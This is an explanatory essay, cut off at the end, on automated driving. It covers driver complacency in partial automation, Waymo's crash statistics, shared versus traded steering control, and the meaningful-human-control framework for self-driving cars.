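Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) dates the trial to autumn 2012. Volunteers from outside the project used Lexus cars on their commutes. They drove to the freeway, merged, settled into a lane and switched the system on. Google told them to pay attention all the time and be ready to take over at any moment, and they signed a promise to do so. They knew a camera was filming them.

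The volunteers liked the system, and one woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook after work. But they soon stopped paying attention. One man turned round at 65 mph (105 km/h) to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Google concluded that people trust a system quickly once they see it work, and then find it hard to switch back to driving. It cited one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely and another in which some took 17 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels nearly 500 metres.

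Lincoln Daily News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature* reports that Google filmed people testing the feature in 2013. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, later told reporters that the footage was "pretty scary". According to the same article, he said drivers found it hard to take over because they had lost awareness of what was happening around them. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* quotes him as saying that the better such a system gets, the more likely people are to trust it too much.

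This company trial showed that instructions, a signed promise and a camera were not enough to keep people attentive. But it lasted only a few weeks, and the company, which sells driverless rides and benefits from the story, published no data. The trial also tested what engineers would now call Level 2, so it doesn't show that a Level 3 driver with ten seconds' warning would fail.

Banks, Shaw and Large review the research in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop* and describe the same problem. They report that automation is most dangerous when it works reliably most of the time, because drivers become complacent and lose track of the situation. They think its full benefits require removing the driver from the task completely, but they want drivers involved at all times until that is possible. Their advice for partial automation is therefore the opposite of Google's decision, though both they and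 Google reject a system that lets people relax and still depends on them.

Removing the human fallback solves this problem, but it also leaves nobody in the car to correct the software if it misinterprets a situation. Whether removing the fallback is worthwhile depends on how often driverless cars crash.

### Crash rates on city streets

Waymo publishes the largest comparison, which sets its driverless cars' crashes against police records for passenger vehicles in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The comparison leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. It counts every crash in which a Waymo struck something or was struck, whoever was at fault.

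Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The table shows injury crashes by type.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
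| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

All these differences are statistically significant at the 95% level. The confidence intervals here are calculated from Waymo's totals with the usual method for counts of rare events, treating the human benchmark as exact. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, a reduction of between 79% and 85%. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the figures are about 3 and 58, and the interval is wider, from 85% to 99%, because there were so few crashes.

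These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police and raises the human figure accordingly. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The serious-injury figure is less certain, because Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report in time. Three additional serious-injury crashes would cut the reduction from 95% to 90%. Some of the miles were also driven with nobody on board who could be hurt, but airbags deploy in empty cars too, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by just as much.

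*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a separate analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports that companies file with the federal government, removed duplicates and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

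The overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute's injury figure nearly matches Waymo's, which is good evidence that the company's main result does not depend on the methods it chose.

Nobody can calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo, because they do not publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across every company that files reports. This method can't show how often the cars crash, but its findings for junctions and single-vehicle crashes agree in direction with Waymo's.

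Older cars without modern safety equipment seem to explain little of Waymo's advantage over human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo that used insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human drivers and 90% fewer than human drivers of the newest cars.

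### Deaths and unfamiliar roads

Waymo does not yet claim a reduction in deaths, because fatal crashes are too rare. Banks and colleagues cite a calculation that a driverless fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 99% confidence that its fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the human rate of *r* = 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, the chance of driving *M* miles without one is e^(−*rM*), which falls to 1% at roughly 300 million miles. A single fatal crash, even one that another driver caused, raises the requirement to about 430 million miles.

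Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo ran the simulations itself, and reconstructing human crashes cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only software would cause.

The record is weak evidence of how the cars would perform in places unlike those five areas. None of them gets much snow, and Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 and that another had tried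 to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280.

Waymo said that its cars hit nothing in the construction zone and that nobody was hurt. It still stopped using freeways nationwide, its second halt to freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. An attentive person at the wheel would probably have noticed the closure, so a human fallback could catch errors like these. The errors don't negate the lower crash rate on city streets, but they show that a company has to demonstrate safety separately on each new kind of road.

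### Driverless services in late 2026

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in some large cities. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Waymo operates in 15 US markets and plans to open in London and Tokyo in 2027. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts 13 operating areas, five of which had freeway service before Waymo paused it. On 2 December, Motional and Uber started a driverless service in Las Vegas at standard fares. Passengers can decline the robotaxi and ask for a human driver.

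In China, Pony.ai runs driverless taxis commercially in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. It had 2,768 robotaxis worldwide at the end of September and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year.

Walford reports an actuarial projection that highly automated cars will remain a small share of privately owned cars for the next decade. Most people who benefit from full automation in the near future will therefore do so as customers of a fleet, and only in the places it serves.

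### Whether safe automation could justify restricting manual driving

Santoni de Sio and Fossa acknowledge that many people enjoy driving and find freedom and self-determination in it, while others distrust the technology or worry about the data it collects. These are not objections to full automation as long as it is optional, because a keen driver can keep a car with a steering wheel while a blind neighbour takes a robotaxi. But if governments restrict manual driving because full automation is safer, some people will lose something they value.

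The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued in 2017, in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, that they should. In their view, it is wrong to sell driverless cars until they are safer than human drivers. Once driverless cars pose less risk to third parties, driving by hand should be illegal, because a human driver will then be the moral equivalent of a drunk robot. Since the argument concerns danger to others, drivers cannot answer it by accepting the risk to themselves. It also has a claim to be about autonomy, because parents who fear traffic may not let a child walk to school. Julian Müller and Jan Gogoll took up the question in 2020 in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*

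The comparison with drunk driving is the weak point in the argument for banning human driving. The law forbids unreasonably high risks, not everything riskier than the safest alternative, which is why old cars are still legal. What counts as unreasonable depends partly on what else a person could do. Driving an ordinary car through a crowded city becomes harder to defend when a driverless ride is cheap and always available. In a village with no such service, a ban would leave people stranded and take away the freedom to travel that makes full automation attractive.

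The crash data don't show whether Waymo is safer than a careful driver, because they compare it with all human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. Waymo also tests its system in simulation against a model of a sober driver with eyes on the road, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so their actual crash rate can't be calculated. The case for taking control from a careful driver is therefore weaker than an 82% reduction suggests. The data better support narrower measures, such as barring convicted drunk drivers from driving by hand where robotaxis are available.

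Manual driving may also become safer. Waymo itself says that automatic emergency braking already prevents about half of rear-end crashes. If human-driven cars can close most of the remaining safety gap with automated cars, a ban on manual driving would take a great deal away from drivers while preventing relatively few crashes.

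## The case for driver and system steering together

Conditional and full automation both assume that, at any moment, either the person or the system drives. David Abbink, Mark Mulder, Erwin Boer, Frank Flemisch and other researchers think the two should control the car together, so that the driver feels what the system is doing and can correct it with a push. This suits drivers who are responsible for the car anyway, but it can't free them to read a newspaper. Most of the evidence for it comes from short simulator runs.

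In *Haptic shared control*, Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) argue that drivers should always remain in control, even if the system's share of the work varies. They say drivers should also interact continuously with the system, get continuous feedback about its limits, and drive better or with less effort than they would alone. A system that relies on takeover requests falls short of these requirements, because it leaves the driver out of the driving until it is about to reach a limit.

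*A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* notes that shared control has no standard definition. In a broad sense, every Level 2 driver shares the driving with the system. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) use the term only when driver and system work on the same part of the task, such as steering, at the same time. They call it traded control when the system steers and the driver only watches, even at Level 2. A driver can share one control and trade another, such as by steering with force guidance while adaptive cruise control handles the speed.

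### The horse and the rider

In 2003, Flemisch and colleagues compared shared steering to horse riding. Horse and rider communicate through forces, and over time they learn each other's habits and limits. The rider does not need to steer the horse around every hole in the path, but the horse notices when the rider picks up the reins.

A rider on a loose rein leaves most of the authority to the horse and lightly feels what it is doing, while a rider on a tight rein imposes a path. Abbink and colleagues describe a flight simulator with both modes. In loose-rein mode, the control stick was stiff around the position the system had calculated as best, so the pilot could feel the system's actions but had to push hard to change them. In tight-rein mode, the stick was less stiff and the pilot did most of the flying. A pilot could switch from loose-rein to tight-rein mode by keeping up a firm push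 on the stick. The system could offer to switch to loose-rein mode or start the change itself.

De Winter objects that the comparison with horse riding does not tell engineers how to build anything, and jokes that riding is difficult and may carry a higher risk of injury and death than any other recreation. The difficulty is a real weakness in the comparison, because riders spend years getting to know horses, while someone who rents a car gets a few minutes at most. But the narrower claim that people can learn through their hands what a machine is about to do doesn't depend on cars being as hard to handle as horses.

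A rider can also ask for a jump without placing the horse's feet, and a driver can likewise request a manoeuvre and let the system carry it out. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, call this sharing at the task level, as opposed to both parties contributing to the same steering input. In the earlier example of the lorry doing 80 km/h, the driver would make the tactical decision to overtake and signal it to the system, which would handle the operational work of checking the next lane, pulling out, passing and moving back in.

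It matters who proposes the manoeuvre, because a driver who asks to overtake has already assessed the traffic, while one who approves a suggestion may only have glanced at it. BMW's motorway system allows both. According to BMW Group's *Smart, safe, symbiotic*, drivers can start an overtaking manoeuvre by looking in the wing mirror, and they use the same look to confirm lane changes that the system suggests before junctions and exits.

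### Guidance through the steering wheel

Haptic shared control works at the operational level. Driver and system both apply force to the steering wheel, and the position of the wheel alone determines where the car goes. The guidance acts like a spring that pulls the wheel towards a moving target:

*T* = *K*(θ_ref − θ)

*T* is the guidance torque, θ is the wheel's current angle, θ_ref is the angle the system has calculated as best, and *K* is the stiffness of the spring. The wheel receives this torque plus the driver's own.

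Suppose the system's target is 10 degrees to the right and the driver wants to go straight. To keep the wheel at zero, the driver must apply 1 newton metre (Nm) of torque if *K* is 0.1 Nm per degree, and 5 Nm if *K* is 0.5. On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that takes about as much force as holding up half a litre of water in the first case and more than two and a half litres in the second. If the driver and the system agree on the angle, the guidance torque is zero.

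Abbink and colleagues call the stiffness *K* the "level of haptic authority". At zero the driver steers unaided, and if the spring is too stiff for anyone to overpower, the car steers itself. In between, a stiffer spring helps more when the system is right but makes its mistakes harder to correct. Designers have mostly chosen the value by trial and error, and *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering* (Huijsing, Pool and colleagues, 2026) still describes the tuning as often heuristic.

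A spring light enough for the driver to overrule also steers poorly on its own, because the tyres pull the wheel back towards the centre. If they pull with 0.1 Nm per degree and the target angle is 10 degrees, a released wheel settles at 5 degrees when *K* is 0.1 and at about 8 degrees when *K* is 0.5. In a 2012 simulator study by Mulder and others, a car with haptic guidance stayed on the road when drivers let go of the wheel, but it strayed further from the middle of the lane than when they held on.

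### Input mixing

A car can also combine the two commands electronically, in what engineers call input mixing:

θ = (1 − α)θ_driver + αθ_system

In this formula, θ is the steering angle the car follows, and α is the system's share of authority, from 0 for manual steering to 1 for automatic steering. The method suits steer-by-wire cars, in which a computer sets the angle of the front wheels.

Averaging two good decisions can produce a bad one. If an obstacle is straight ahead, the driver may steer 10 degrees left (−10) while the system steers 10 degrees right (+10). With α at 0.5, the result is zero, so the car drives into an obstacle that either would have avoided alone. Giving the driver somewhat more authority does not help much, since the car still turns only 2 degrees left when α is 0.4.

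Haptic shared control can end in the same stalemate if the driver pushes no harder than the spring. But the driver can feel the opposing force and push through it, whereas with input mixing the steering wheel may turn freely while the car doesn't follow. Abbink and colleagues add, about an aircraft design of this kind, that mixing changes how the vehicle responds to a given input. Pilots are therefore likely to lose their feel for how the aircraft handles, which they would need if the automation failed. Nobody had studied such long-term effects when Abbink and colleagues wrote.

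### Adapting authority to danger and to the driver

Both *K* and α can vary. Abbink and Mulder's group at Delft University of Technology built an accelerator pedal that stiffens as the car gets closer to the vehicle in front. Their steering guidance predicts how far the car will be from the ideal path in 0.7 seconds, converts that distance into torque, and stiffens as the car nears the edge of the lane.

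Guidance of this kind gets in the way when the driver means to leave the lane. When Griffiths and Gillespie (2005) put obstacles in the lane, drivers with guidance hit more of them than drivers without it. A car could switch the guidance off whenever the driver indicates, but drivers sometimes forget to indicate. Tsoi and others (2010) had the system change its target to the next lane if the driver steered firmly enough and the surroundings allowed it. The driver felt resistance, like pushing the car over a small hill, and using the indicator reduced it.

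For sudden obstacles, Della Penna and others (2010) instead reduced the stiffness around the steering angle that leads into the obstacle. In the most urgent cases the stiffness became negative, so going straight on took effort while swerving to either side was easy. The driver picked the side, and the guidance then helped to steer that way quickly. In a simulator, drivers crashed less often than without help and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner, a time in which a car at 100 km/h travels nearly 3 metres. Of these designs, this one does most for the driver's actual control, because the system gives its full help without choosing the direction.

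Authority can also depend on the driver's state. Wang, Suga and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement*, used the electrical activity of drivers' forearm muscles to estimate how tightly they gripped the wheel. Ten men aged 20 to 25 made double lane changes at 50 km/h in a simulator. They drove with no guidance, two fixed levels of guidance, guidance that weakened as their grip tightened, and guidance that strengthened as their grip tightened.

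Guidance that weakened as drivers tightened their grip gave the best results. At the end of the first lane change, drivers using it were on average 28 centimetres from the centre of the new lane, compared with 44 centimetres without guidance. Strong fixed guidance gave 34 centimetres, which was not statistically significantly different from the adaptive result. Grip averaged only about 8% of each driver's maximum, so the guidance that weakened with grip must have stayed close to full strength most of the time, and the guidance that grew with grip must have stayed close to zero. The experiment therefore mainly compared strong guidance with weak guidance, and provides little evidence about the value of adapting to the driver.

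### What the experiments found

Haptic guidance usually makes steering somewhat more accurate and much less tiring. The first four rows of the table come from simulator studies that de Winter and colleagues cite, and the last row comes from the grip experiment.

| Measure | Driver alone | With haptic guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre, narrow road | 8.7 cm | 7.4 cm |
| Average distance from lane centre, wider road | 23 cm | 14 to 16 cm |
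| Average speed | 105.7 km/h | 113.3 km/h |
| Variation in the time gap to the car ahead | 0.48 s | 0.49 to 0.55 s |
| Driver's steering torque in a double lane change | 1.10 Nm | 0.60 Nm (strong guidance) |

Griffiths and Gillespie also found that guidance improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced the need to look at the road by about 29%.

The speeds in the table come from the narrow-road study, in which drivers gained just over a centimetre in accuracy but drove 7% faster. The extra speed gives a car about 15% more kinetic energy in a crash, which outweighs the small gain in accuracy. Weakening the guidance above a certain speed prevented the speeding, so designers who expect the problem can deal with it.

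The most striking result in favour of shared steering comes from a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and others, in which the sensors failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers using haptic shared control stayed in their lane, while every driver who had left the steering to the automation went off the road.

De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations*, argued that such moments matter more than routine accuracy, and worried about guidance that suddenly disengages. Judging by the torque figures, a driver who had been supplying 0.60 Nm would have to apply over 80% more as soon as the guidance stopped. A driver holding 5 Nm against mistaken guidance would instead be applying too much force, and the wheel would swing in the direction the driver was pushing.

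There is less evidence from real cars. In 2022, Petermeijer and others compared traded control with haptic shared control on a test track, using the same steering software for both. The car's path passed uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. With traded control, drivers took over, which turned the automation off. With haptic shared control, they could steer wider and keep the system on, but they felt it pulling against them. They preferred shared control.

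Abbink and colleagues admitted in 2011 that most studies compared guidance with manual driving instead of with automation, and often assumed the automation was perfect. The team also expected shared control to preserve drivers' skills and awareness, but had no proof. More than a decade later, Petermeijer could still find little evidence that drivers who are physically engaged, for example by keeping both hands on the wheel, stay mentally engaged.

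### Abbink against de Winter

Abbink and Joost de Winter, colleagues at Delft, debated the question in front of their students for about ten years before publishing the arguments with Sebastiaan Petermeijer. They agree on six problems that automation causes. Drivers lose track of the road or of what the system is doing, their skills fade, and their workload swings between boredom and panic. Drivers also take more risks, trust the system too much, or stop using it. Abbink blames traded control for these problems. De Winter thinks shared control has many of the same problems and offers little benefit.

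Abbink begins by claiming that cars will need human help for a long time. He points out that a plane took off, flew and landed automatically in 1947, yet airliners still carry two pilots. Trading control works in aviation because pilots, unlike drivers, are selected and trained, follow strict procedures and usually have time to react. De Winter replied in 2022 that Waymo was already running driverless cars and that Mercedes-Benz had a Level 3 system. Events have since supported him on Waymo, at least on city streets, but Mercedes has paused its system.

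Abbink mainly argues that drivers who feel the system's forces learn its limits, so they trust it the right amount and can respond quickly when it fails. De Winter answers that drivers who follow the target path closely may feel hardly any force and cannot tell from the wheel whether the system is on. Volvo's Pilot Assist needs status lights and hands-on-wheel warnings for this reason. De Winter adds that driving skills may also fade, since research on learning movements suggests that physical guidance doesn't help people learn and may hinder them. It is unknown whether sharing control erodes driving skills less than trading control does.

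De Winter calls the experiment with the bend unrealistic because it combined a total sensor failure, the worst possible moment and drivers who misunderstood their role. He prefers to count all the crashes each design would cause or prevent, using figures from a simulator study of emergency swerves around a pedestrian. If the automation steered correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%, then in 1,000 emergencies there would be 10 collisions with full automatic steering, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance. The automation steers wrongly in only 10 of the 1,000 emergencies, so at least 45 of the 55 collisions under strong guidance must happen when the system is right and the driver fails to follow it.

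This is de Winter's best argument, although the 99% is his own assumption. It also applies only to emergencies, when a driver has almost no time to contribute. Abbink accepts automatic emergency braking for that reason. It acts at the last moment, perhaps 0.8 seconds before impact, and nobody drives carelessly because they expect it to save them. De Winter accuses him of removing an awkward counterexample from the debate. But emergency braking and everyday steering are different tasks, and a car can leave the first to the system while driver and system share the second. The collision figures are a good reason to let a reliable system override the driver in the last second before a crash, but they do little to support letting it steer alone for the rest of the trip.

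Abbink has a harder time answering the objection that driver and system may disagree over lane changes. No system can predict the driver's intentions perfectly, so it may sometimes pull the wrong way. De Winter cites a survey in which drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because the steering felt uncomfortable. Drivers who find the force on the steering wheel annoying may switch the system off.

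Petermeijer concludes that each side is right about different roads. The driver and system can trade control if the system can detect trouble early enough to warn the driver, or can stop safely by itself. If the system's limits are unclear and problems arise suddenly, as in city traffic, the driver needs to be involved already. On the most complex streets, even shared control may have to give way to manual driving. He admits that his curves of performance against complexity are hypothetical, and better software should widen the range of roads where trading control is safe.

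Abbink himself considers traded control the best solution once carmakers take responsibility for what happens while the automation is on. His case for sharing control therefore applies only to cars whose drivers remain responsible, which means Level 2. BMW and Mercedes have gone back to Level 2, so his case now applies to more of the market than it would have if their Level 3 systems had succeeded.

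### No time off for the driver

Shared control cannot give drivers free time, because they must do part of the steering and judge whether the system's part is right. Someone absorbed in a film could leave a hand on the wheel and feel the system's pull, but would not know whether to resist it. Guidance strong enough to need no judgement from the driver would be automatic steering.

Abbink accepts this drawback and replies that drivers shouldn't let their attention wander under traded control either. That is true at Level 2 but not at Level 3, where the system is designed to drive without supervision. On the 50-minute commute described earlier, shared control would free no time, although the driver might arrive less tired. It also wouldn't help people who cannot drive.

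A car could still use both methods on one trip, trading control on the motorway and sharing it in town. Sharing control might also smooth the transition from system back to driver. Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues tested this idea in *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control*.

### Cars that accept a light touch

Many Level 2 cars now let the driver steer a little without switching the assistance off, which the industry calls cooperative steering. This falls short of what Abbink proposes, since some of these cars also let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but it removes the abrupt choice between the system's steering and the driver's.

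BMW's iX3, the first model in its Neue Klasse range, lets the driver steer, brake and accelerate lightly without switching off the assistance. After gentle braking, the car speeds up again to its set speed, according to BMW. BMW Group's *Symbiotic Drive* explains that the system works out what the driver intends from the steering and from where the driver is looking. BMW says the iX3 is the first car with cooperative braking, but *Hands off! An on-the-road demo of Mercedes’ advanced new driver assist* describes a very similar feature in the Mercedes CLA. Light braking slows the CLA without cancelling the cruise control, and the car then returns to its earlier speed.

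Mercedes goes further with MB.Drive Assist Pro, a city system it already sells in China and plans to bring to Germany and the US in 2027, according to Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO*. Driving Vision News' *Mercedes urban point to point driving in Sindelfingen* (2026) reports that on a test ride, neither steering nor pressing the accelerator necessarily turned the system off. Mobility Engineering's *Riding Along With Mercedes and Its in-city Driver Assistance System* reports Mercedes's claim that steering against the system takes no more effort than ordinary driving. That is comfortable, but it gives up part of the horse-and-rider idea, because a driver who meets no resistance cannot feel that the system was about to do something else.

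The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated cooperative steering in 14 systems on cars from model years 2021 to 2024 in *Partial automation safeguards*. Eleven systems, from BMW, Ford, Genesis, Lexus, Mercedes, Nissan and Volvo, earned the top mark. General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving got the lowest, although the ratings cover 2023 versions of the Tesla systems. When the driver steers, Autopilot switches off until the driver turns it back on. Super Cruise stops centring the car, then resumes, sometimes after a delay, once the driver has returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering.

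Nine of the 11 systems with a top mark for steering, including those from BMW, Mercedes and Volvo, have a poor overall rating, mostly because they monitor the driver badly or can be used with other safety features switched off. The institute still wants lane centring to allow for the driver's steering, because a system that switches off whenever the driver steers may discourage drivers from taking part (IIHS, *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards*, 2024).

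A survey of 1,260 owners gives this some support. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) compared owners of Ford and Nissan cars, which had cooperative steering, with owners of General Motors and Tesla cars, which did not. The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel when passing a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, and 48% less likely when the trailer had been weaving. They were also 26% to 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side of their lane.

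Hands-on-wheel rules probably don't explain the difference, since each group included one brand that allowed hands-free driving and one that did not. But Tesla buyers may differ from Ford buyers in other ways, and what owners say they would do is weaker evidence than what they do on the road. Most owners in both groups believed that their car kept helping when they steered, so if the design does influence drivers, it seems to do so through habit, without their knowing how the system works.

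## The case that control need not lie with the driver

Abbink wants drivers to keep steering, but another group of philosophers and engineers, many of them also at Delft, argue that a car can be under proper human control even when nobody inside it is driving. In their view, the car must respond to the right human reasons, and some person, who could be an engineer or an official, must understand it well enough to answer for what it does. The argument works well as an account of responsibility, but it protects the individual driver much less than the word "control" suggests.

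### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments wanted people, not computers, to keep control of decisions to use lethal force, but nobody had defined this control precisely enough for engineers to design for it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for such control and suggested that these could also apply to self-driving cars.

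The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them. Whether a system meets this condition depends on how it would behave if the circumstances were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies, but sorted new pictures correctly only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A car that slowed down for painted stripes instead of for pedestrians would have the same defect, because it would slow down at zebra crossings but not for a person crossing elsewhere.

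A good safety record is therefore evidence of tracking only under the conditions in which it was recorded. Waymo's cars injure few people on city streets, but the ones that drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 did not respond to the reasons for closing it.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and can see that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The idea comes from ordinary judgements about blame. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but is still responsible, because the crash traces back to an earlier decision to drink. When a car drives itself, responsibility may trace back to someone other than the driver, such as the engineer who approved the software.

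Both conditions adapt a theory of moral responsibility that the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. In their view, people are responsible for an action if it results from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of that process. They add that meaningful control doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon has meaningful control over it but is still committing a crime.

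### Why hands on the wheel are not enough

In 2016 a Tesla driver died when his car hit a white lorry while Autopilot was on. The system had failed to distinguish the lorry from the sky. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver was supposed to be watching the road.

Suppose a driver in the same situation has both hands on the wheel but trusts the system to detect the lorry. The car would respond if the driver steered or braked, but the driver does neither. The car fails the tracking condition because it responds to the driver's immediate commands but not to the driver's wish to arrive alive. It can also fail the tracing condition. The engineers may know exactly what the system cannot detect but regard the driver as responsible, while the driver accepts the responsibility but overestimates the system. No single person then has both the knowledge and the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and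 van den Hoven describe the same gap between the programmers of a weapon and the officers who use it.

Partial automation may also require more understanding from drivers. In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) counted what a newly licensed European driver must be able to do at each level of automation. For driving without automation, they listed 128 skills, 254 rules and 65 responses that require conscious reasoning about unfamiliar situations. For Level 2, they listed 114 skills and 81 such responses. The counts are rough, since they give checking the oil the same weight as merging into traffic. Still, they suggest that Level 2 removes some routine work and adds occasions when the driver has to work out what is going on.

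A driverless car could meet both conditions. If it follows traffic law and the unwritten conventions of the road, it responds to the reasons of lawmakers and other road users. Road design can help, for example by giving separate lanes to cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. The car meets the tracing condition if someone at the company understands the system's limits and accepts responsibility for putting it on the road. In *Ethics and Self-driving Cars* (2016), Santoni de Sio thought this possible in principle but problematic with the technology and laws of the time. He expected a driver or supervisor to stay involved for another 10 to 15 years. Driverless robotaxis arrived sooner, though with some remote help.

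### From the steering wheel to the law

To apply the tracking condition, a designer has to know which reasons count. In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed an answer for cars that switch between manual and automated driving, which is to order reasons by how directly they influence what the car does. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) develops this approach further.

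When a car steers right to leave a motorway, the most immediate reason is the driver's intention to turn the wheel. More distant reasons are the decision to take this exit, the plan to get home and the wish to get there safely. The more distant a reason is, the longer it applies and the more ways there are to satisfy it. A plan to get home leaves the system free to choose a lane, whereas an intention to steer right leaves it almost no choice.

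The near end of the scale matches Michon's operational level, followed by tactical decisions and then travel plans, which match his strategic level. The scale then continues beyond Michon's model to laws and social values. Michon described the tasks of a single driver, so his model does not include the reasons of a lawmaker or a cyclist.

On this scale, the Tesla in the 2016 crash responded well to near reasons and badly to distant ones. It would have braked if the driver had pressed the pedal, but it didn't detect that he was in no position to intervene, so it could not stop in time to serve his plan of arriving safely. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes mean more human control. This seems right for a case like the crash, where the driver's aim was clear and a better system would have served it.

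They also suggest that when reasons conflict, the car should act on the nearest reason that does not clash with a more distant one. For example, if a driver steering by hand in fog is heading for a wreck she cannot see, the car swerves, because her plan to get home safely takes priority over her intention to go straight on.

### Four properties to check

Tracking and tracing are still too abstract to build into a car. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, a group that includes Abbink, turned them into four properties that a designer or inspector can look for:

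- The system has an explicit moral operational design domain, which covers where it ought to operate as well as where it can. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but that is not an acceptable use of it.
- The people and the software have suitable and compatible representations, for instance of the situation and of what each can do.
- A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
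- Explicit links connect the system's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate the properties with an imaginary car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself. The driver must supervise it constantly, the car does not monitor the driver, and the maker's advertising emphasizes its autonomous features. The researchers call the car conditionally automated, but under SAE International's standard it is Level 2 because the driver must supervise it.

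This car appears to lack at least two of the properties. Its advertising encourages drivers to think the car doesn't need them, although the system depends on them. The driver must also do all the supervising, which Google's trial with its own employees suggests many people cannot keep up. An inspector could check both points without settling any deep philosophical question. The moral operational design domain is harder to check, because people disagree about where a car ought to drive.

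### Thirteen reasons for a manoeuvre

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts what an automated car should take into account when it plans a manoeuvre. Twelve were academics and six worked in industry, mostly in the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. The researchers sorted the answers into 13 categories and assigned them to Michon's three levels plus a normative level for ethical principles, laws and social norms.

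| Category of reason | Levels | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory compliance | Normative, tactical, operational | Drive like a predictable "good driver" |
| Social legitimacy | Normative, tactical | Be courteous and avoid seeming threatening |
| Environmental responsibility | Normative, strategic | Keep traffic flowing smoothly to save fuel |
| Fairness and equality | Normative, strategic, tactical | Avoid special lanes that shut out people who can't afford an automated car |
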